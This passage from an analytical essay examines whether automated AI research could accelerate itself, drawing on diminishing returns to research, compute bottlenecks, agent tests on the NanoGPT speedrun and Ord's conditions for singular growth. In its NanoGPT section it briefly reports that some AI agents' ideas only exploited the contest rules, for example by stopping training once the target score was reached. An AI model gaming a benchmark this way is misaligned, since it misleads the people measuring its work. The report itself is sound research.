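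However, restoring the link would not be enough to restore the acceleration. In Kremer's model, 1% better technology brought 3% more inventors, so the loop could accelerate with r as low as 1/3. In a software-only loop, 1% better algorithms bring only 1% more automated researchers, so r has to be above 1. Buying more chips with the proceeds would lower that threshold. But the long acceleration of population growth is not enough to establish that AI research would meet the stricter software-only threshold.

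Kremer's article does contain figures that would pass this test. He combined the historical pattern with modern growth rates, of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population, and arrived at exponents that imply an r of 2. However, he used the whole population as the measure of research effort. The number of researchers grew considerably faster than the population during the twentieth century, and if it grew by 4% a year, the same technological progress would imply an r of only 0.5.

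## Diminishing returns to research

A software-only loop accelerates only if r is above 1. Later improvements tend to take more research effort than earlier ones, a pattern economists call diminishing returns, and this lowers r.

### Why later improvements cost more

People usually make the easy improvements first. The NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest, provides an unusually full record of this. Contestants compete to train a small language model in the least time on eight chips of a fixed type, to a fixed standard roughly equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) estimated that making training 1% faster cost roughly $200 of people's time up to about the nineteenth record, and about $2,500 after that. The early contestants mostly borrowed published techniques, while later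 ones more often had to invent their own. Part of the rise is due to the $200 leaving out what the original inventors spent.

A method can also approach a limit. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. Mathematicians have found methods with lower exponents, and METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) traces the record from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. The exponent can never fall below 2, because any method has to read all the numbers, and nobody knows whether it can reach 2.

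Complexity also makes research harder, because researchers have to learn more before they can contribute and each change can disturb more of what already works. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors' age at first patent was rising and their teams were growing. In AI, Lambert writes in an Interconnects essay that more than 90% of the difficulty of the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, where improving a model at one task can easily make it worse at others. Having to learn more should slow AI less than it slows people, because a company can copy a trained model together with everything it has learned. But automated researchers would still have to make all the parts work together.

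### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of returns to research. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of researchers is calculated as research spending divided by the pay of college graduates, so money spent on equipment counts as the researchers it could have hired. Research productivity would stay constant if a team of fixed size could keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year, but it fell in nearly every case the paper examined.

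The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown roughly 35% a year. By 2014, keeping that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* reports that yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose by about 1.5% a year while research productivity in farming fell by 4–6%. Research effort on corn and soybeans grew at least sixfold, according to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun.

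The 2017 draft by Bloom, Jones and colleagues contains one exception to the decline in research productivity, which rose slightly for cotton under a broad measure of research. For the United States as a whole, research effort grew 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

Research productivity falls further when a technology advances further, so a steep fall doesn't necessarily mean a high β. To find β, the economists divided the rate of decline by the growth rate of the technology. For chips that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3 (3.4 in the draft and 3.1 in the published article). The economists set λ, the allowance for duplicated effort, to 1 in these calculations, so r is 1/β.

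| | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed US firms, by sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Corn | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |

Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet they have the mildest diminishing returns in the table. Their research productivity fell quickly because companies kept hiring researchers, who pushed the technology a long way. Chips have an r of 5, so a loop in which they did the research would accelerate easily if doubling the number of transistors also doubled the amount of research. That assumption is generous, and if doubling the research took four times as many transistors, r would be 2.5.

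Some of the measured decline may have other causes. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more of their research budgets defending their market position. They also concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, because they count ideas in percentage gains.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate r for AI software by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency grows tenfold in a year (3.3 doublings) while research effort triples (1.6 doublings), r is about 2.1. This shortcut is exact only if both have grown at steady rates.

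An earlier survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried several estimation methods on software and other technologies. Its results suggest that software progress would not accelerate by itself if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. It was much less clear whether progress would accelerate if AI did the research, because some estimates of r were above 1 and others were below it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that r is probably above 1. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and that of training language models about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running a language model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimated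 that software alone doubled in efficiency about every six months, and judged that the number of researchers had grown more slowly. But in their evidence on older software, nearly half of all classes of algorithm hardly improved on large problems over several decades.

More recent estimates of software progress are higher but no more certain. In a 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which puts r at the threshold of 1. The table shows how much r depends on the two growth rates.

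| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if it triples | r if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 50× | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Efficiency is hard to measure because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, and models soon reach top marks on the tests that researchers use to compare them. The few available comparisons can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the computing power. If software kept improving at that pace, it would become 244 million times more efficient in a year. Ho also notes that his earlier work treated every company's software as equally good at any given date, which could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

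Research effort is no easier to measure. A company's headcount includes people who do no research, and it leaves out computing power for experiments and, increasingly, the work of AI models. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If this work counts as research, effort may now be growing much faster than staff numbers, which would make r lower than estimates based on headcount.

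Even a well-measured r would describe only research as people have done it so far. Some of the measured progress depended on larger training runs, so it might not continue on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the usual assumption that any number of researchers can usefully work at once.

### Better data and the difficulty of checking

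Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI's essay, drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, attributes much of the gap to training data. Developers once trained models on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages, pay experts to write material, and use existing models to generate more. One data supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

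In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and needed 3% of the computing power. Like most estimates of efficiency, that figure leaves out the computing power used to train the larger model. Distillation can give a company many cheap copies of an ability it already has, but it doesn't normally produce a model more capable than the original. Training on larger models' output cannot explain all the measured progress in efficiency, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress.

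If better data is behind much of the progress, the loop could slow down when those gains run out. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the later stages of training, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its results, because AI could help design more of those tasks.

Such practice works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a promising research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Checking is also expensive in some of the most important research. A new method for the first stage of training may look good in a small model, but the developer might have to spend millions of dollars on computing power to learn whether it works in a large one. Lambert adds that a model can score better on the standard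 measure of prediction error without becoming more useful to its users.

### Agents that pick the low apples

AI agents, which write, run and revise programs with little supervision, already find improvements that experts have missed. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let one work for about two days on the code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Google's AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, made an important piece of the code that trains those models 23% faster.

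Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how agents can do this without replacing researchers. They compare an agent to a robot in an orchard that picks quickly and cheaply but only reaches the lower branches. Let h be the share of apples within its reach, x the money spent on human pickers and y the money spent on the robot. With a and b as the speeds at which people and the robot find apples, the share left on the tree is

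h·e^(−ax−by) + (1 − h)·e^(−ax)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and the robot can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose that the robot can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money (h = 0.3, a = 1, b = 10). If each works alone on a budget of 0.1, the robot picks 19% of the apples and people pick 10%. On a budget of 1, the robot picks 30% and people pick 63%. Doubling the budget to 2 gains the robot almost nothing but raises people's share to 86%. The robot and people pick equal shares at a budget of about 0.34.

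A company in this position should spend on agents first and switch to people when the easy gains run out. Its researchers then start further ahead, but each dollar spent on them still yields the same percentage of the remaining improvements. Each new AI model therefore brings a jump in progress but doesn't change the pace afterward. By contrast, models of research in which AI makes every researcher more productive predict a lasting increase in the pace.

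Running more copies doesn't help much either. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated in spring 2026 that an agent could contribute a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem, but a second agent could not add as much. A plausible reason, given by Lambert, is that copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions.

The model also describes self-improvement if the robot grows taller as it eats the apples. Suppose each extra 1% of the harvest raises its reach by two points on a scale of 100, and each of those points holds 0.6% of the apples. The next harvest is then 1.2% larger, and the gain after that is larger still. If the higher branches hold only 0.4% per point, an extra 1% leads to a gain of only 0.8%, and the gains shrink. The outcome depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents, and nobody has a good way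 to count them.

The model leaves out some things that could make agents more valuable. For example, agents help people work faster, and a human discovery can put new apples within an agent's reach.

### How far agents got on NanoGPT

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun by measuring each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. For the same money, the agent would achieve more than the researchers below that budget and less above it.

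The researchers first estimated how much it costs people to make training faster. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. From this and estimates for the other records, the researchers concluded that each 1% speedup takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. They then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend over five days, with access to 32 chips. The models started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026.

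GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when the researchers repeated the measurements. Training times vary a little from run to run, and the agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5, with a speed-up of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. Those gains are equivalent to one or two typical human contributions, in a contest that has taken about $250,000 of human labour.

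Most of the gains came early, and then they leveled off. The newer models kept finding improvements, but they had to double their spending each time for a similar gain. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the ideas only exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached the target score.

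These horizons are rough estimates. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% gain cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The estimate of human costs leaves out chips and much background thinking, so it is probably too low, which makes the agents look worse than they are. Earlier AI contributions had also taken some of the easy gains before the test began. But the agents spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, many of them probably wasteful, and METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised their final speed-up much. Horizons rose from zero for GPT-5 to thousands of dollars for its successors, which suggests that they are growing quickly, and stronger models have appeared since.

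The same study contains evidence against diminishing returns. As contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% reduction took about the same amount of labour. Over that range β was close to 0, so a fixed team could have sustained exponential growth. The contestants said that good ideas were becoming scarcer but that their skills and tools were improving. The researchers doubt that this balance would last over a wider range, and the labour estimates are too rough to rule out a moderate β.

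### A spurt that runs out

Agents that are good at only some kinds of research can still cause a burst of acceleration. Take again the training run that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes and their computing costs add up, the overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let both processes start at 2, which makes A equal to 1. Perfecting the second process removes the term 1/A2 and merely doubles A.

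To see the spurt, suppose better AI speeds up research on the second process so much that the growth rate of A2 rises with the cube of A. The numbers are invented.

| A2 | A | Growth rate of A2 | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 338% | 84% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 601% | 55% |
| 200 | 1.98 | 776% | 8% |

Overall growth accelerates at first and then collapses, even though work on the second process keeps speeding up. A company that tracked only that process would see an explosion throughout.

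AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up shortened Gemini's training by just 1%, which implies that the improved code had accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made that code run instantly, training would still have taken about 95% as long. A broader set of skills raises the limit. If AI can improve processes that account for 90% of the cost, overall efficiency can rise up to tenfold, and at 99% it can rise up to a hundredfold.

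### Whether new methods renew the gains

Researchers who expect a longer acceleration reply that new methods will make further easy gains possible, much as successive S-shaped curves sustained growth in the model by Ge and colleagues. One example in AI is Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which NanoGPT contestants introduced in October 2024. Muon alone cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models thousands of times larger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of models that reason step by step before they answer.

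Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 41-fold for the economy as a whole. This is evidence against the general form of this argument, that productivity falls within every product line but holds steady overall because inventors keep moving on, as they did from steam to electricity to semiconductors. New methods kept growth going for most of a century, but finding them took more and more research. The argument could still be right if all the extra researchers had worked on improving old products while the number looking for new ones stayed the same, but the economists think that unlikely.

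To check whether AI has begun to change this pattern, METR examined seven long-running records of software optimisation and computational efficiency. It found no clear acceleration by August 2026. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and AI has contributed only one tiny speed improvement. Gurobi, a program for solving planning problems, became 13% faster in 2022 but less than 1% faster in 2025. An AI system set a speed record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

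Other kinds of discovery have sped up. People reported 9 security flaws in the data-transfer program cURL in all of 2025, and 36 in the first half of 2026. In OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. These could also be easy discoveries, since old software contains many flaws that are fairly easy to confirm. It is harder to describe the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939, as easy. In 2026, as METR notes, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample showing that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. So the shallow changes that agents made to NanoGPT are a poor guide to what they will be able to find in a few years. AI companies may also be keeping their best discoveries about training secret, in which case the public records would understate the acceleration.

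The historical record suggests that any one technology will most likely keep improving as research effort rises. But historically that effort came from people, and it grew slowly. At the rate American research effort has risen since the 1930s, cumulative effort would take about 160 years to grow a thousandfold. With r at only 0.5, that increase would make a technology about 32 times better. AI might supply that much effort within a few years, if developers have enough computing power to test its ideas.

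## Computing power as a limit on automated AI research

AI researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, which requires chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, making training data and other research. If the company gained a million AI researchers tomorrow, they would all have to share the same chips. The company could buy more, but that would take much longer than improving its software.

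### A cap on the pace of research

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function. Let E be the computing power available for experiments, L the research labour, whether human or automated, and R the research they produce together:

R = (sE^ρ + (1 − s)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If we set E and L to 1 today, R is also 1. The weight s measures how much experiments matter at present, since 1% more computing power raises R by s%. The exponent ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one limits research.

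If L grows without limit while E stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches s^(1/ρ). When s is 0.5 and ρ is −1, this limit is 2, so even infinite labour would only double the pace of research. The table shows the pace relative to today's when s is 0.5.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no cap |
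| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The cap is also sensitive to s, the weight on experiments. For ρ = −0.2, raising s from one half to two thirds lowers the cap from 32 to less than 8.

Once R reaches its cap, automated labour adds nothing further to the feedback, and the exponent p falls back to 1 − β. The technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth slows if ideas are getting harder to find.

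How much a given cap matters therefore depends on β. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, that λ is 1, and that a company wants a 100,000-fold gain in one year. Its research would have to run at five times today's pace if β is 0, about 20 times if β is 0.2, the value for computer chips, and about 270 times if β is 0.5. A cap of 32 would allow that gain only if diminishing returns were mild, and a cap of 4 would rule it out in all three cases.

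### What factories can tell us about AI research

Most estimates of ρ come from industries that combine workers with machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, puts their range at −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps from just under 2 to about 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had picked out an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4 and a cap of about six. They argued that complements this strong would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold.

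Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the comparison. The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also tend to measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and ρ appears to be closer to 0. Automated researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

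The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, a company of top human researchers could already reach a sixfold cap, and superhuman researchers would add nothing. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they make such a low cap look doubtful.

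### An attempt to measure it at AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory estimates with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and there is a cap.

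Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power. A company that can easily use chips in place of people will buy more chips per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will barely change its mix. σ is the percentage change in chips per employee that results from this 1% rise.

Whitfill and Wu did this in two ways, which gave opposite answers. In one version, the research input is the amount of computing power. In the other, it is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, so the same chips can run fewer experiments as models grow.

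| Estimate of σ | Computing power as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A σ of 2.58 means that labour can readily replace computing power. σ cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

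The contradiction comes from two trends. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing power and staff were good substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments rather than replacing them with more staff, which is what we would expect if they needed both.

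The condition for acceleration depends on which version is right. If σ is above 1, automated research accelerates when λ is greater than β, which is the condition r > 1 from the simple model. If σ is below 1 and the supply of experiments is fixed, it keeps accelerating only if β is negative. A negative β would mean that even a fixed team of people would produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

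Their data cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research that year, excluding final training runs, used about nine times as much computing power as those runs. Getting the ratio wrong would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but any change in it could distort both results. The assumption is particularly damaging to the second version because it gives every company the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and that number is one of the inputs whose effect Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

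The first version has better data, but it also has a problem, because accounting for the size of training runs changed σ completely and should have made no difference if computing power were the right input. The last row of the table also shows that calculating chip prices differently is enough to push the first version's σ below 1. Even then the cap would be loose, since a σ of 0.89 implies a ρ of about −0.12, which limits research to roughly 300 times today's pace if s is 0.5.

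### Getting more from each experiment

The disagreement is largely about whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If they don't, better algorithms will loosen the cap. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on its chips and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both E and L double, so R doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The loop then accelerates if r is above 1, as it would without a cap.

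Better algorithms do not remove this limit if useful experiments have to be close to the frontier. They reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they improve the largest training run by the same factor, so the next experiment has to match a more advanced model. The number of near-frontier experiments is still the computing power available for research divided by the computing power used for training.

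Davidson replies that researchers might be able to learn from experiments that use a shrinking share of a company's chips. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that the experiments leading companies consider small have grown too. A test on hundreds of modern chips may be small compared with the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more computing power than most researchers had a few years ago. Such mid-sized tests may be enough to identify promising ideas, in which case researchers don't need frontier-scale experiments but still need a lot of chips.

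Automated researchers could also save computing power by designing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and making all the code run faster. Or they could work on things that need fewer large experiments, such as better training data or the software that lets a model use tools. Davidson argues that companies would shift their effort to whichever route was least constrained by computing power. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, which is another reason to distrust the manufacturing estimates.

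Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This range rests heavily on a judgement, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, that a cap below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower cap. With ρ between −0.2 and 0, Davidson expects computing power to make little difference in the early stages of an acceleration. The table above suggests that this slightly understates its effect, because with 1,000 times the labour, research runs at 32 times today's pace if ρ is 0 but only 10 times if ρ is −0.2.

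Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year. Effective training compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still gives roughly a 15% chance of that much software progress in a year, which is within Davidson's range.

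### Lower returns even without a cap

Fixed computing power would weaken the loop even if ρ were 0. The production function then becomes R = E^s × L^(1−s), so 1% more labour yields only (1 − s)% more research. Progress accelerates only if (1 − s)r is greater than 1.

Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated s in 2025 from OpenAI's spending. In 2024 the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research, which gives computing power a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including the stock they receive as pay and a wider range of research costs, raises the share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settled on two thirds. This cuts the effective returns to a third of r, so r would have to exceed 3, and all of their central estimates were below that.

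In their figures for OpenAI, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. With a two-thirds weight on computing power, r comes to about 0.96, and the effective returns are a third of that, or 0.32. If efficiency actually grew tenfold a year, as Ho now thinks, r would be about 2 and the effective returns 0.67. Efficiency would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year for the effective returns to exceed 1, and that rate is still within Ho's 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

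The threefold cut is also uncertain. The estimate assumes that OpenAI divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on chips achieves as much as the last dollar spent on people. It also assumes a fixed number of experiments, and the cut would be smaller if better algorithms reduced the computing power each experiment needs.

These results also matter for other forecasts, such as Tadepalli's simulations, in which progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips in 49% of cases. The model includes only the chips that run automated researchers and leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training. Its central estimate of the returns to efficiency is 1.07, so even a small loss from either shortage would take it below the threshold of 1.

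Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of existing data will not help much and researchers should run experiments instead. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much progress they make. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data. The largest of these tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest having AI agents do the research work in such trials. A survey would be cheaper, and could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

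### Ideas that work only at large scale

Besides the computing power needed to test them, some ideas may need a large training run before they are worth much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much extra computing power the model needed to reach the same standard. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the computing power. Together, the tested improvements and the switch to the modern type of network made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale, far less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

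Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. The biggest change was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, to the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a low standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A better way of dividing computing power between a bigger model and more data multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the researchers' estimated total gain of 3,360-fold.

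If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas actually came from using a few old ones in ever larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the study, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if they had stayed at 10^18 calculations. Most of that slower progress would still have come from the transformer.

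This would affect a software-only loop in two ways. First, estimates of r would be too high, because some of the gains they attribute to researchers came from bigger training runs. Second, a good idea may look unremarkable in a small test. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that researchers tested mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern. It became valuable once models were much larger.

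The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, from experiments of at most 10^18 calculations to training runs of 10^23. Their estimate of the total has also halved since the conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gave 6,930-fold. The experiments did not test better data or the later stages of training, which may account for much of the recent progress. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing power used to train them.

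### Whether researchers would find different ideas

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, and they use an extreme case to show why that could matter. Suppose a model's capability equals its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of its algorithms. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, after which further improvements have no effect.

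But they also suggest that researchers may have found ideas of this kind because computing power was growing. A company that expects to have four times as much next year has little reason to look for methods that work especially well with a fixed amount. Economists call the tendency of inventors to look for ways to save whatever is scarce directed technical change. If the supply of chips stopped growing, automated researchers could turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

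DeepSeek offers a partial test of the idea that scarcity redirects research, because American export controls limited its access to the best chips. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. Its researchers had found several ways to save computing power, which supports the idea. Josephson notes, however, that the most useful of these methods work best in large models, so DeepSeek still needed a big training run to benefit.

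Ho doubts that many powerful ideas for small computing budgets remain undiscovered, because researchers would probably have found them already. That objection is weaker if few people were looking, and progress has been rapid where people did look, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a fixed set of chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because such figures measure time, they include gains from using chips more efficiently as well as from needing fewer calculations. They also concern small models, and although the Muon optimizer carried over to much larger ones, other techniques may not.

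## Time and coordination: work that cannot be done all at once

Even an AI company with unlimited chips would have to do some steps in order. A model has to finish training before it can help build the next one, and an experiment that depends on an earlier result can't start until that result is in. These dependencies limit how quickly each cycle of improvement can finish and how many researchers can usefully work at the same time.

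### Growth that comes in rounds

The equation dA/dt = kA^p treats growth as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Real loops have a delay. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

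Let A_n be the level of a technology after n rounds. Each round adds a gain that depends on the level already reached:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

A is finite after any number of rounds, because it is the starting value plus finitely many finite gains. If f(A) = A², the continuous equation (the case p = 2) reaches infinity at a finite date. In rounds, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it never reaches infinity.

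A can therefore reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. The generation time of round n, T_n, must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the sum of all the generation times to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over journeys made of infinitely many shrinking stages. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, and their sum grows without limit. The gains must also add up to infinity, or A would only approach a ceiling.

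Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if both conditions hold, and only then. With ΔA_n for the gain in round n, they are

ΣT_n < ∞ and ΣΔA_n = ∞

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish by any date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, A never passes a fixed level. If the generation times have a finite sum but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every level before then.

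Meeting one condition easily does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but the generation time falls only as 1/n, so A never reaches infinity. In another, round n adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. A then does reach infinity, in about 100 years if the first round takes one year.

### A minimum length for each round

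Suppose capability doubles in each round, the first round takes two years, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Capability then reaches infinity at year four. Yudkowsky's early sketch uses these intervals, and Ord finds the same example in a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

If no round can take less than a month, the rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. The table compares capability, relative to the start, with and without this minimum.

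| | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 4 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
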